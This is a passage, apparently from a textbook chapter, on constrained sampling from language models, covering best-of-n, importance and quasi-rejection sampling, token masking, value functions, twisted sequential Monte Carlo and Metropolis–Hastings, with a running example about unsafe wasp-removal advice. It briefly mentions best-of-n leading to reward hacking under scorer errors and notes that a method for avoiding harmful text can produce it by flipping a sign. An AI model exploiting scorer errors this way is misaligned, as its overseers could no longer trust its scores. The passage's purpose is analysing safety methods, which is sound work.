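The effective sample size equals n, its maximum, when all weights are equal, as the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) notes. Suppose that one of ten drafts has weight 1 and the other nine have weight 0.01. The weights sum to 1.09 and their squares to 1.0009, so the effective sample size is 1.09²/1.0009, or about 1.2. The program would return the heavy draft 92% of the time. If that draft has a fault that the energy doesn't measure, the batch contains no real alternative, and a fresh batch might well give a very different answer. Rejection sampling would do no better with the same drafts. If it used the largest weight in the batch as its limit, it would keep 1.09 drafts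 on average. According to *Inference with finite time series II* (2025), this average is never larger than the effective sample size.

A high effective sample size is much less informative than a low one. If the batch had missed the one good draft, all ten weights would have been 0.01 and the effective sample size would have been 10, the maximum, even though all ten drafts would have been bad. The average weight, which estimates Z, is also worth checking, but it too will be misleading if the batch misses a rare good answer, because it will underestimate Z. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, traced the formula's derivation and found so many assumptions and approximations that they doubted it reasonably approximates what it is meant to measure. Chatterjee and Diaconis raise a similar objection to judging convergence by the variance of the samples.

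### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws n drafts and returns the one with the lowest energy. It has no λ, and only the ranking of the drafts matters, so doubling the energies, or squaring them if none are negative, doesn't change the result. This is convenient because energies have no natural units. The drawback is that drawing more drafts changes the target distribution, whereas in importance resampling it brings the output closer to a fixed target.

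The table shows how often each method returns the two unsafe answers to the wasp question.

| Drafts | Resampling (λ = 1): insecticide | Resampling (λ = 1): petrol | Best-of-n: insecticide | Best-of-n: petrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.258 | 0.041 | 0.180 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.179 | 0.013 | 0.0003 | below 0.0001 |
| No limit | 0.165 | 0.011 | 0 | 0 |

With ten drafts, best-of-n is already close to a hard ban on unsafe answers. It returns the petrol answer only if all n drafts recommend petrol (probability 0.15ⁿ), and an unsafe answer of either kind only if all n drafts are unsafe (probability 0.45ⁿ). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the general formula. If F(y) is the probability that a new draft scores no better than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly worse, best-of-n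 returns y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, assuming no ties. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) accordingly treats best-of-n as an approximation to the target's single most probable answer, not a way of sampling from the target.

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model is at most log n − (n−1)/n, which for n = 16 is 1.83 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Many papers had stated this formula as the exact value, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, the base model has two equally likely answers, so the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the wasp example, the maximum is 0.598, the divergence of the hard ban. The formula is nearly exact when the same answer rarely appears twice in a batch, as with long answers, and when ties are rare. A scorer that only passes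 or fails answers produces ties constantly, and then the divergence stays below log(1/Z) if the program breaks ties at random.

The bound grows slowly with n, and doubling its value at n = 16 takes 106 drafts. Best-of-n with a modest n therefore stays fairly close to the base model, which helps preserve the model's other abilities but also limits how much the method can correct. Beirami and colleagues also show that an answer from best-of-n beats a fresh draft, by the scorer's own ranking, at most n/(n+1) of the time, which is 94% for n = 16.

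### Drafting from another model

All these costs depend on the distance between the target and the model that writes the drafts. A program can therefore save drafts by taking them from a third distribution, r, that lies closer to the target, such as the base model with the safety rule in its prompt. The weights have to correct for the switch:

w(y) = p(y) · exp(−λE(y)) / r(y)

This ratio may be enormous for an answer that r rarely produces, and rejection sampling requires a known upper bound on it. In *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) dropped that requirement. Their quasi-rejection sampling accepts a draft with probability min(1, w(y)/β), where the user chooses β. If β is at least as large as every weight, this is ordinary rejection sampling. Otherwise, the accepted answers follow a distribution proportional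 to the smaller of p(y) · exp(−λE(y)) and β · r(y), so answers with weights above β appear too rarely.

The error is at most the probability that the target gives to those answers. The error here is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. A larger β reduces the error but lowers the acceptance rate, and the program can estimate both from its drafts. In the wasp example, with drafts from the base model, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises the acceptance rate from 67% to 79% but also raises the share of petrol answers from 1.1% to 1.9%.

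Eikema and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. When they required the output to contain the word "Wikileaks" and drafted from GPT-2 itself, about one draft in 10,000 qualified. Adding a prompt that mentioned Wikileaks, or drafting from a version of the model trained for the constraint, gave much higher acceptance rates but slightly reduced accuracy.

In a second test, the target was a set of biographies that were all about scientists, half of them women. Only 0.14% of the base model's biographies were about female scientists. A model trained towards the target wrote about scientists 69.0% of the time and about women 27.3% of the time. Adding quasi-rejection sampling that accepted one draft in ten raised these figures to 99.7% and 44.8%. Accepting one in a thousand, which takes a hundred times as many drafts, raised them to 99.8% and 49.5%. The checks only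 counted pronouns and profession words, so these experiments show how many drafts are needed when a program can apply the rule reliably, which is the easy case for a safety rule.

### When best-of-n is close to optimal

The discussion so far has assumed that the energy is correct. If the scorer is imperfect, reproducing the target exactly may not be the right aim. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) bounded how far the true quality of best-of-n's answers can fall short of a good comparison model's. Their bound has two parts. One shrinks as 1/n, because more drafts make it more likely that at least one is good. The other grows as √n times the scorer's error, because more drafts make it more likely that the scorer overrates one of them. With the best choice of n, the bound is proportional to the error to the power 2/3, so making the error 1,000 times smaller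 makes the bound only 100 times smaller, compared with 1,000 times smaller for the best possible method.

Suppose no answer is more than M times as likely under the comparison model as under the base model. Then best-of-n with n roughly equal to M reaches the optimum, up to a logarithmic factor. Huang and colleagues also propose a method that reaches the optimum more generally. It replaces the exponential weight with one that is zero below a threshold and rises linearly above it. This limits the weight of any single answer, so a badly overrated one can do less damage. They also show that in some cases the exponential target misses the optimal guarantee at every strength, which is a real objection to using that target with a learned energy.

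Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reached a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n by using a different measure. They counted how often an answer beats a draft from the base model, regardless of the margin. On this measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. They add that in the earlier experiments, tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the more complicated method or needed fewer drafts.

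The two results don't conflict, but which one matters more for safety depends on whether some violations are much worse than others. If they are, an average that accounts for the size of the harm is a better measure than a win rate, which a rare disaster barely changes. For a pass-or-fail rule, the two measures coincide, and a well-tuned best-of-n does nearly as well as any method can with the same drafts and scorer. But tuning is difficult because the right n depends on the scorer's error, which can differ from prompt to prompt.

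Softened versions are meant to make the results less sensitive to the choice of n. Sriraman and Block's version picks at random from the best-scoring 1/M of the drafts. In energy terms, this is a hard ban on drafts above an energy threshold that depends on the prompt, and drawing more drafts no longer weakens the guarantee. But the threshold is relative to the other drafts, so if M = 16 and 99.9% of the drafts recommend petrol, most of the top sixteenth will too.

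Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend importance resampling by raising the base model's probability to an adjustable power, which lets the program favour answers that are likely under the base model. They set the weights using a few examples with known correct scores, and report better robustness to scorer errors on visual questions and mathematics. Softening alone may not help much. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on robot-control models with 75 candidate actions at a time. The improvement was modest, and no single softening strength was best on both performance measures for every type of scorer error.

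### Answers the base model never drafts

A program that chooses among drafts can't return an answer that none of them contains. The chance that a given answer appears among n drafts is at most n times its base probability, so with 16 drafts no selection method can make any answer more than 16 times as likely as it was under the base model. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a softmax gives every finite text some probability, but a good answer can be so rare that no practical number of drafts will contain it. Many systems, however, draw each token only from the k most probable ones, so an answer that needs any other token has probability zero. Eikema and colleagues show that when the drafting model can't produce some of the texts in the target distribution, raising β no longer drives their error bound to zero. The bound levels off at the total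 probability that the target distribution gives to those texts.

On the manipulative prompt, a set of sixteen drafts includes the harmless answer only 1.6% of the time. In the remaining cases, best-of-n returns the petrol answer, however accurate the energy function is. Importance resampling does the same under a soft penalty. Under a hard ban, all its weights are zero, so it can't select a draft. Rejection sampling with a limit of sixteen drafts can detect the failure and return a fixed refusal. None of these methods can combine drafts. If one draft names the right insecticide and another has the warning about protective clothing, the program can return only one of them.

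## Steering the answer token by token

Drawing complete drafts is wasteful when most of them go wrong in the first few words. A program can intervene sooner by changing the base model's probabilities before drawing each token. The simplest change is token masking, which gives zero probability to every token that would make the answer invalid and rescales the others to add up to one. Many systems use masking to make language models write valid JSON (a common data format) or database queries. Masking ensures that the answers are valid, but they don't follow the target distribution.

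### Why masking is not conditioning

Suppose the base model can begin an answer with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5. A continuation sampled from the model is valid 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. A valid answer can begin with either token, so masking leaves the split at 50/50. Conditioning on validity multiplies each token's probability by the chance that its continuation is valid, which gives 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 for A and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for B, or 1.1% and 98.9% after normalising. Masking starts with A about 45 times as often as conditioning does, and then has to force the model to choose tokens it would rarely have chosen.

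*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. A grammar accepts 00000 and any five-digit binary string that starts with 1, which makes 17 valid strings, and the base model gives all 32 five-digit binary strings the same probability. Conditioning on validity gives each valid string a probability of 1/17. Masking invalid digits at each step allows either digit at the first step, so half of the outputs start with 0 and can only continue with zeros, which gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

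*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives a formula that explains this result. Let α be the total probability that the base model gives to the permitted tokens at one step. Masking divides the probabilities of those tokens by α, so it divides the probability of a whole answer by the product of its αs. For 00000 the product is 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16, and dividing the base probability of 1/32 by 1/16 gives 1/2. Conditioning instead divides the probability of every valid answer by the same number, Z. Compared with conditioning, masking therefore favours answers with a small product, which are those where the base model gave little probability to the permitted tokens along the way.

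Masking can distort the model's distribution almost totally. In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured this distortion for Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on strings of 16 balanced brackets nested at most three deep. The total variation distance between the masked and the correct distribution was 0.996, where 1 would mean no overlap. Without a mask, the model had about one chance in ten million of writing a valid string. On JSON languages with 3 to 24 valid strings, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. These languages are tiny because the researchers had to list every valid string to compute the correct distribution. They also prove that masking is exact only if every permitted token is equally likely to lead to a valid completion.

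Masking can enforce more than grammar. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) uses it to stop a language model from writing C programs that divide by zero or follow a null pointer. Before permitting a token, the system uses an automated theorem prover to check that at least one safe program begins with the text so far plus that token. This check doesn't account for how likely the base model is to write a safe completion, so masking still distorts the relative probabilities of the programs it allows.

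For a rule about advice, testing whether an opening has any safe completion would exclude almost nothing, because nearly every opening has one. An answer that begins "Pour petrol on it" could still continue "is what some people will tell you, but never do it". A useful method therefore has to estimate how probable the safe completions are.

### The value function

Let x be an unfinished answer and t a candidate for the next token. Define h(x) as the average of exp(−λE(y)) over all the ways in which the base model might finish x. The constrained model should then draw t with probability

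q(t | x) = p(t | x) · h(xt) / h(x)

where xt is x followed by t. This is the formula that Deng and colleagues wrote down in 2020 and judged impractical to use directly. Under a hard ban, h(x) is the probability that the base model will finish x validly, and *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives the formula for that case from Bayes' rule. Masking replaces h with 1 for every permitted token. The function h, or its logarithm V, is the value function. For an empty answer, h equals Z.

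Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, build the value function backwards from complete texts. Each token has an immediate score r, which here is log p(t | x). The end marker's immediate score also includes −λE(y), because the energy applies only to a complete answer. The token score s that the constrained model needs is the immediate score plus the value of what follows:

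s(x, t) = r(x, t) + V(xt)

V(x) = log Σ exp( s(x, t) )

The sum runs over all candidate tokens t. Nothing follows the end marker, so its token score is its immediate score. In the example with A and B, token A has an immediate score of log 0.5 = −0.69 and a value of log 0.01 = −4.61, for a total of −5.30. Token B has the same immediate score and a value of −0.11, for a total of −0.80. Applying the softmax function to these two totals gives A a probability of 1.1% and B a probability of 98.9%.

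These scores also give the right probability for a whole answer. The softmax gives token t a probability of exp(s(x, t) − V(x)), which equals exp(r(x, t) + V(xt) − V(x)). In the product of these probabilities over an answer y, the value added at each step cancels the value subtracted at the next. Only the immediate scores and the value of the empty answer remain, so the product is p(y) · exp(−λE(y)) / Z, the probability of y under the target distribution.

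Steering by exact values can greatly reduce computation. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) points out that a constraint that at most doubles the probability of any token can still make some answers 2^H times as likely, where H is the number of tokens. For 100 tokens, rejection sampling on complete drafts could need about 10³⁰ drafts, whereas rejection sampling on each token with exact values needs about two tries per token.

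### Two descriptions of the same distribution

Blondel and colleagues prove that for texts up to a fixed maximum length, the conversion between immediate scores and token scores is one to one. Every energy function corresponds to a next-token model with exactly the same distribution, and vice versa, so in this sense an ordinary language model is already an energy-based model.

Converting token scores to an energy takes far less computation than converting an energy to token scores. To get an energy, the program only subtracts the value of the next step from each score, which it can do for all positions in parallel. The number of operations is proportional to the vocabulary size times the length. Getting token scores from an energy requires working back from every possible ending, so the number of operations grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length, as it does for computing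 Z.

The equivalence assumes unlimited capacity, as if a model could store a separate score for every possible unfinished text. A real energy network can process a whole text in both directions, but a next-token model has only the text so far, and its scores must account for everything that may follow. Blondel and colleagues leave open how much harder this makes the token scores to learn. In their experiments, on tiny models for which they could compute Z exactly, the two kinds of model reached the same minimum loss, with similar loss curves throughout training.

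For learned scores that are only approximately right, they prove a bound that does not need unlimited capacity:

KL ≤ 2T × (largest error in any token score)

where T is the maximum length. If every score for a 100-token answer is within 0.01 of the correct one, the divergence is at most 2 nats. That is a weak guarantee, considering that banning both unsafe answers in the wasp example moved the distribution by only 0.598. The largest error is also a maximum over every possible unfinished answer, including those that nobody has tested, so a developer cannot measure it.

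Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that training a model to predict one token at a time makes it short-sighted. Blondel and colleagues use the equivalence to reply that the best possible next-token model already takes the future into account through V, so the difficulty lies in reaching that optimum and not in the training objective.

### Learning to score unfinished answers

Computing h exactly is impractical for most constraints. Nie and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-hard for general grammars, even when the base model ignores context entirely. No efficient algorithm is known for #P-hard problems, so practical systems estimate h.

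One approach is to train a network, called a prefix scorer, on unfinished texts. FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier to predict from the beginning of a text whether the finished text will have a wanted property, giving each beginning the same label as the complete text it came from. During generation, the program multiplies the base probability of each candidate token by the classifier's prediction. Controlled decoding (Mudgal et al., 2023) instead trains the scorer to minimise the squared difference between its output and the finished text's score. With enough data and capacity, both losses train the scorer to output the average score over completions, provided that the base model writes the completions.

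The scorer should be trained to predict the average of exp(−λ × energy) rather than the average energy. If half of an opening's completions have energy 0 and the other half have energy 10, then h is 0.5 at λ = 1. A scorer trained to predict the average energy would return 5, and exp(−5) is 0.0067, about 74 times too low. The program would then almost never use an opening that leads to a good answer half the time.

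For grammars, a very small scorer can be enough. Özgü and colleagues' SHIM uses the parser's state and any partly written word or symbol, both of which masking software already tracks. They drew 1,000 unconstrained completions per grammar from the language model, labelled every token according to whether the finished text was valid, and fitted a logistic regression or a small neural network. On average, SHIM cut the KL divergence from the correct distribution by a factor of four to five compared with masking, while taking at most 1.25 times as long. They also compared SHIM with ASAp, which Park and colleagues proposed to correct the distortion, according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025). ASAp repeatedly samples and reweights for every request, and it ran up to 20 times slower than masking and had about ten times the divergence of SHIM.

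Simpler corrections are less reliable. In a separate comparison on bracket strings, Nie and colleagues found a total variation distance of 0.418 with masking, 0.359 with a rule that looked one token ahead, and 0.014 with exact values. The one-token rule added almost no computation, but it made the results worse for some JSON formats.

A scorer for a safety rule has to work from the text itself, because no parser tracks how close an answer is to dangerous advice. In *Unlocking Anticipatory Text Generation*, Tu, Yavuz and colleagues (2023) tried this without any training. They measured the probability a language model gave to a description of the constraint, such as "This will be a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment", right after the unfinished text. They tested the idea on a simpler constraint, using models to pick which of two texts was more likely to contain certain keywords. Accuracy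 was high for whole sentences but dropped sharply for unfinished ones that differed only in their last word, although many models still scored above 60%.

On 1,000 prompts, even this weak scorer lowered the toxicity probability of Falcon-7B-Instruct from 0.215 to 0.125 and that of Alpaca-7B-Instruct from 0.140 to 0.108. The outputs also became less varied, with the share of distinct three-word sequences falling from 0.843 to 0.762 for Falcon and from 0.745 to 0.574 for Alpaca. Both are small models from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about current ones, but unfinished text is still harder to judge because much of the text needed to judge it hasn't been written yet.

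Scoring each candidate token separately multiplies the computation, so Tu and colleagues rescored only the 50 most probable tokens in their toxicity test. A network can instead score the entire vocabulary in a single pass, as the base model does. A blunter method bans tokens whose estimated value falls below a threshold and leaves the rest unchanged.

### Growing many answers in parallel

A program that writes a single answer cannot recover when the scorer is wrong. Sequential Monte Carlo reduces this risk by growing many partial answers, called particles, at once. At each step, the program adds a token to every particle and computes a weight for each. It then draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, copying promising particles and dropping poor ones.

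Suppose 100 particles have just received their first token, which is A for 50 of them and B for the other 50. With exact values, the weights are 0.01 for A and 0.9 for B. After resampling, on average 1.1 particles start with A and 98.9 with B, which are the correct proportions. The program then uses nearly all of its remaining computation on openings that are likely to succeed.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, use a learned estimate of h, which they call a twist function. If ĥ is the estimate and g is the distribution from which the program draws tokens, the weight at each step is

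w = p(t | x) / g(t | x) × ĥ(xt) / ĥ(x)

At the last step, exp(−λE(y)) replaces ĥ(xt). When the program multiplies the weights along an answer, the estimates cancel, leaving the same importance weight as for a complete draft. The output therefore approaches the target distribution as the number of particles grows, even if the estimates are poor. Poor estimates increase the number of particles needed, because the program may discard an opening that would have led to a good answer.

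Zhao and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories, a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, by steering it towards stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one by rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of drafts. Importance sampling from the base model generally found none. Sequential Monte Carlo with the learned twists came close to the target given enough particles. When the program also used the twists to choose each token, it needed orders of magnitude fewer particles, and resampling made no further difference because the tokens were already well chosen.

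They measured how close the samples were to the target by bounding log Z from both sides. Sequential Monte Carlo gives a lower bound, and a run that includes one exact sample from the target gives an upper bound. The gap between these bounds limits how far the method's output can be from the target. This makes it possible to compare ways of learning the twists with each other and with training a model towards the target. The table shows KL divergences in both directions for two softer targets, toxic stories and one-star product reviews, with a single sample per answer and no resampling.

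| Method | Toxic: KL(output‖target) | Toxic: KL(target‖output) | Reviews: KL(output‖target) | Reviews: KL(target‖output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Twists by noise-contrastive estimation | 1.71 | 1.98 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Twists by reinforcement learning | 1.52 | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.77 |
| Model trained with PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.87 |
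| Model trained with DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Zhao and colleagues introduced the contrastive method, which raises the twist on beginnings of texts from the target and lowers it on beginnings that the current twists favour. PPO trains a model to minimise the divergence in the first direction, and DPG does the same in the second. The contrastive method did best on reviews and about as well as the trained models on toxic stories. On a third task, filling in missing text, DPG did best in both directions.

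The toxicity experiment is evidence that twists can find rare text, which is useful for estimating how often a model misbehaves. It is much weaker evidence that they can enforce a safety rule, because the model was tiny, the prompt was always the same, and the same classifier was used to define toxicity and score the results. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a method for avoiding harmful text can also be used to produce it by changing a sign.

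Other versions don't use learned twists. According to Zhao and colleagues, Lew and colleagues used sequential Monte Carlo in 2023 with information from at most a few tokens ahead. Loula and colleagues applied it to syntactic and semantic constraints in 2025, and Rohatgi and colleagues list that work among methods that measure progress with a heuristic instead of an estimated value function. For code, a parser or type checker can supply such a heuristic. A heuristic is useful only if it helps predict how the text will end, and a safety check on unfinished advice is often a poor predictor.

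### Estimating values from sampled continuations

Another way to estimate the value of an opening is to finish it several times and average the results. Li and colleagues do this in ETS, which needs no trained scorer. ETS writes an answer in a few stages. At each stage it draws M candidates for the next stretch of text, finishes each candidate K times, and averages exp(−λE) over the K endings. It then picks one candidate with probability proportional to its average. With one stage and a very large λ, ETS reduces to best-of-n.

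The method is slow because it has to finish so many texts. A faster version, ETS-IS, has a smaller model write the endings and corrects for the switch with importance weights. Li and colleagues tested both on mathematics, science and programming questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen3-8B, with running time relative to the base model. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that retrains the model.

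| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | Average of four tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.0 | 58.5 | 60.6 | 1× |
| Best-of-n | 65.2 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 5.2× |
| ETS-IS | 66.2 | 68.9 | 66.5 | 5.3× |
| ETS | 72.4 | 71.3 | 69.3 | 7.4× |
| GRPO | 69.2 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 1× |

ETS was more accurate than best-of-n but took longer. At nearly equal running time, ETS-IS was only negligibly more accurate than best-of-n on average. Giving best-of-n more computation might not have made it as accurate as ETS, because in a test on programming questions it got worse as the number of drafts grew. Drawing more candidates helped ETS more than completing each one more times, and K = 3 was a good compromise. On LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, ETS took 30.6 times as long as the base model and raised the average from 46.7 to 51.0.

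The energy in these tests came from a majority vote, so an ending scored well if its final answer matched the most common answer among the samples. This makes sense in mathematics, where wrong answers tend to differ from each other. On the manipulative prompt about the wasps' nest, a majority vote would choose petrol. A safety energy could replace the vote, but three endings are too few to detect rare outcomes. If 1% of the continuations of an opening comply with a hard rule, three endings will all break it 97% of the time, and the estimate of h will be zero.

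### How small errors grow

Errors in the value function can accumulate as the answer gets longer. In the worst case, every error pushes the same way. If each error makes a certain answer's next token 5% too likely, then after 100 tokens the answer is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, times as likely as it should be. If the errors were independent and as often too low as too high, they would largely cancel, and the answer's probability would typically be off by a factor of about 1.6. But a trained scorer's errors are seldom independent. For example, a scorer that overrates a polite tone will do so in every sentence.

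Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate the problem with an alphabet of three letters, a, b and c, which the base model uses equally often. The rule forbids c, so the correct output is a random sequence of a's and b's. Suppose the scorer is exact except that it overrates every text ending in a by 5%. Then the program writes the letter a 51.2% of the time instead of 50%. Over 100 letters the difference is hard to notice, although a text containing only a's becomes 11 times too likely. The total variation distance between the output and the target grows at least in proportion to the square root of the length until it nears its maximum, so over 10,000 letters the two differ markedly.

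In their other example, the scorer's estimate is always within a factor of two of the true value, but it lags by one token, so every candidate for the next token gets the same score. Steering by it therefore leaves the base model's output unchanged. A classifier that recognises dangerous advice only after the word "petrol" has appeared would fail in a similar way.

The cancellation described earlier prevents this growth when the values are exact. If one step's value is too high, the cancellation works only if the next steps' values are too high by a matching amount. Learned estimates usually lack this consistency. Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors don't multiply if the estimates are the exact values for some other constraint, even a slightly wrong one. This may explain why methods that learn values implicitly, in a form that guarantees consistency, have seemed to steer better than separately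 trained scorers.

### Going back

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy, VGB, lets the program delete tokens. It treats generation as a random walk on a tree in which every unfinished answer branches into its possible extensions. From an unfinished answer x, the walk stays at x with probability one half. Otherwise, it adds a token t with weight p(t | x) · ĥ(xt) or deletes the last token with weight ĥ(x).

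If the values are exact, the forward weights add up to ĥ(x), so the walk is equally likely to advance or retreat. If the scorer has overrated x, the extensions have lower values and a retreat becomes more likely, so the walk can undo an earlier mistake. For example, if x has an estimated value of 0.9 but its extensions average 0.1, the walk goes back nine times out of ten when it moves.

In the long run, the walk also visits complete answers in the target proportions, provided the program uses their true energy. Multiplying all the weights at each text x by p(x) gives the step from x to xt and the step back the same weight, p(xt) · ĥ(xt). A walk with this symmetry eventually visits each text in proportion to the total weight of its connections. A complete answer y has only one connection, to the text without its last token, with weight p(y) · exp(−λE(y)). Errors in the values of unfinished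 answers affect only how long the walk takes to reach the target proportions.

If every estimate is within a constant factor of the true value, the number of moves needed for a complete answer grows roughly as the cube of its length, or as the square with a modification that makes the walk spend more time at complete answers. This is far better than exponential growth, but even with the modification, a 100-token answer takes on the order of 10,000 moves, ignoring constant factors, compared with 100 steps for ordinary generation. Deletions also make it awkward to show users an answer while the program is writing it.

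The guarantee is weaker when the estimates are good only on average over the target distribution and the program lacks the true energy. VGB still gives most typical answers a reasonable share of probability, but its output need not match the target. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient method can achieve even this under some weaker conditions, including a limit on the absolute error of the values. An absolute error of 0.01 hardly matters when h is 0.9, but it can double the estimate when h is 0.01. Squared-error training penalises absolute errors, so a scorer with a low training loss may still be too inaccurate for VGB, especially on prompts where safe answers are rare.

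In experiments with trained scorers, VGB came closer to the target than ordinary steering on the three-letter task, and its advantage grew with length. It found valid answers faster on a task designed to delay the scorer's feedback. When a small transformer completed bracket strings, no tested setting of the standard methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.

The results on ordinary language models were more modest. When Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of their lengths from 92.2 to 69.8, but it did about as well as ordinary steering on the types of objects used and the number of distinct tests. The same model also had to write 32-token sentences without the letter "e". For this task, VGB used a simple formula instead of a trained scorer, and GPT-4o-mini judged its sentences more coherent than those produced by masking. Most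 of these gains required extra computation. To save time, the researchers also stopped each walk at its first complete answer, which can bias the output and isn't covered by the guarantee. A program could exactly check every rule in these experiments. If VGB used a learned safety energy instead, it would reproduce any mistakes in that energy.

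## Revising a whole text by repeated small changes

The VGB walk can undo a mistake, but only by deleting everything that follows it. If an answer about wasps opens recklessly and continues sensibly, the program has to delete the sensible part to change the opening. Other methods start from a complete text and change it piece by piece. They need no value function, because there is always a complete text for the energy function to score. However, the text may need a great many changes before it is a fair draw from the target distribution.

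The general technique is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each item depends only on the one before it, and here each item is a whole text. With the right rule for moving between texts, the chain eventually visits each text in proportion to its target probability, wherever it started.

### One Metropolis–Hastings step

The standard rule is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which dates from 1953 and 1970. From the current text y, a proposal distribution r suggests a new text y′ with probability r(y′ | y). The program moves to y′ with probability

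A = min( 1, q(y′) · r(y | y′) / ( q(y) · r(y′ | y) ) )

and otherwise stays at y for another step. Both q(y′) and q(y) contain the factor 1/Z, so Z cancels, leaving

A = min( 1, p(y′) · exp(−λE(y′)) · r(y | y′) / ( p(y) · exp(−λE(y)) · r(y′ | y) ) )

Suppose the chain in the wasp example is at the insecticide answer and λ = 1. The product p · exp(−E) is 0.110 for that answer and 0.050 for the advice to wait until winter. Suppose also that the proposal distribution gives probability 0.2 to changing the insecticide answer into the waiting answer, and 0.4 to the opposite change. When the program proposes waiting, it accepts with probability (0.050 × 0.4) / (0.110 × 0.2), or 0.91. When it proposes the opposite change, the ratio is 1.10, so it always accepts.

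Under the target distribution, the insecticide answer has probability 0.165 and the waiting answer has probability 0.075. The flow from insecticide to waiting is 0.165 × 0.2 × 0.91 = 0.030 per step, and the flow back is 0.075 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.030. This equality, known as detailed balance, means that a chain that has reached the target distribution stays there. To reach it from any starting point, the chain must also be able to get from every text to every other and must not cycle at fixed intervals. Leaving out the r terms would cut the acceptance probability from 0.91 to 0.45 and make the insecticide answer 4.4 times as common as the waiting answer instead of 2.2 times.

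### Changing one word, or the whole sentence

*Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022) proposes changes with BERT, a model trained to fill in blanks from the words on both sides. The program hides one token, draws a replacement from BERT's predictions, and accepts or rejects the new sentence. It visits every position 8 to 15 times. The energy is a weighted sum of a fluency score from BERT, a classifier's score for the wanted property and, for revisions, the distance from the original sentence. The fluency score replaces the base model, so the target is exp(−E)/Z.

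On Yelp reviews, the method reversed the sentiment of 90% of sentences, according to a classifier that was not part of the energy, compared with 80% for the better of two earlier systems. It changed an average of 2.8 words per sentence. When it wrote new 20-token sentences, 96% had the intended sentiment according to the classifier in the energy, but only 66% did according to an outside classifier. Much of the apparent success was therefore specific to one classifier. Human judges preferred its sentences to those of an earlier gradient-based method 71% of the time at 12 tokens, but 47% of the time at 50 tokens.

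Changing one word at a time works poorly when two words have to change together. *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (Forristal, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of turning "How are you?" into "How art thou?". The chain has to pass through "How art you?", which is neither modern nor Shakespearean English. If that sentence's energy were 7 units higher than the original's, a program with symmetric proposals would accept it about once in 1,100 attempts. BERT also can't add or remove tokens, so the length never changes.

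Their block sampler prompts a larger model, Flan-T5-XXL, to rewrite the entire sentence at each step. They tested it on a target they could also sample exactly, the paraphrases that the language model LLaMA-7B writes for one sentence. After 10 steps, the block sampler's average energy was closer to that of the exact samples than the one-word sampler's was after 130 steps.

The block sampler only approximates Metropolis–Hastings. Flan-T5 often returned the sentence unchanged, which slowed the chain, so Forristal and colleagues replaced the probability of the reverse edit in the acceptance formula with the probability of leaving the sentence unchanged. They acknowledge that the chain is then no longer guaranteed to converge. They also ran ten chains at once and kept the lowest-energy result, a form of best-of-n.

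The fairest comparison is therefore with ordinary best-of-n, using the same model and energy. In the formality tests, both methods had 100 proposals per sentence. When making informal sentences formal, the block sampler scored 0.504 on a combined measure of style, meaning and fluency, against 0.408 for best-of-n. Making formal sentences informal was easier, and the scores were 0.382 and 0.385. Repeated revision helped only when good answers were rare among first drafts.

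### Following the gradient

Random proposals do not use the energy function to choose which words to change. If the energy comes from a neural network, a program can compute its gradient, which gives the direction in which the energy rises fastest. Langevin dynamics takes small steps in the opposite direction and adds random noise to each, so the chain samples low-energy regions instead of settling at one minimum.

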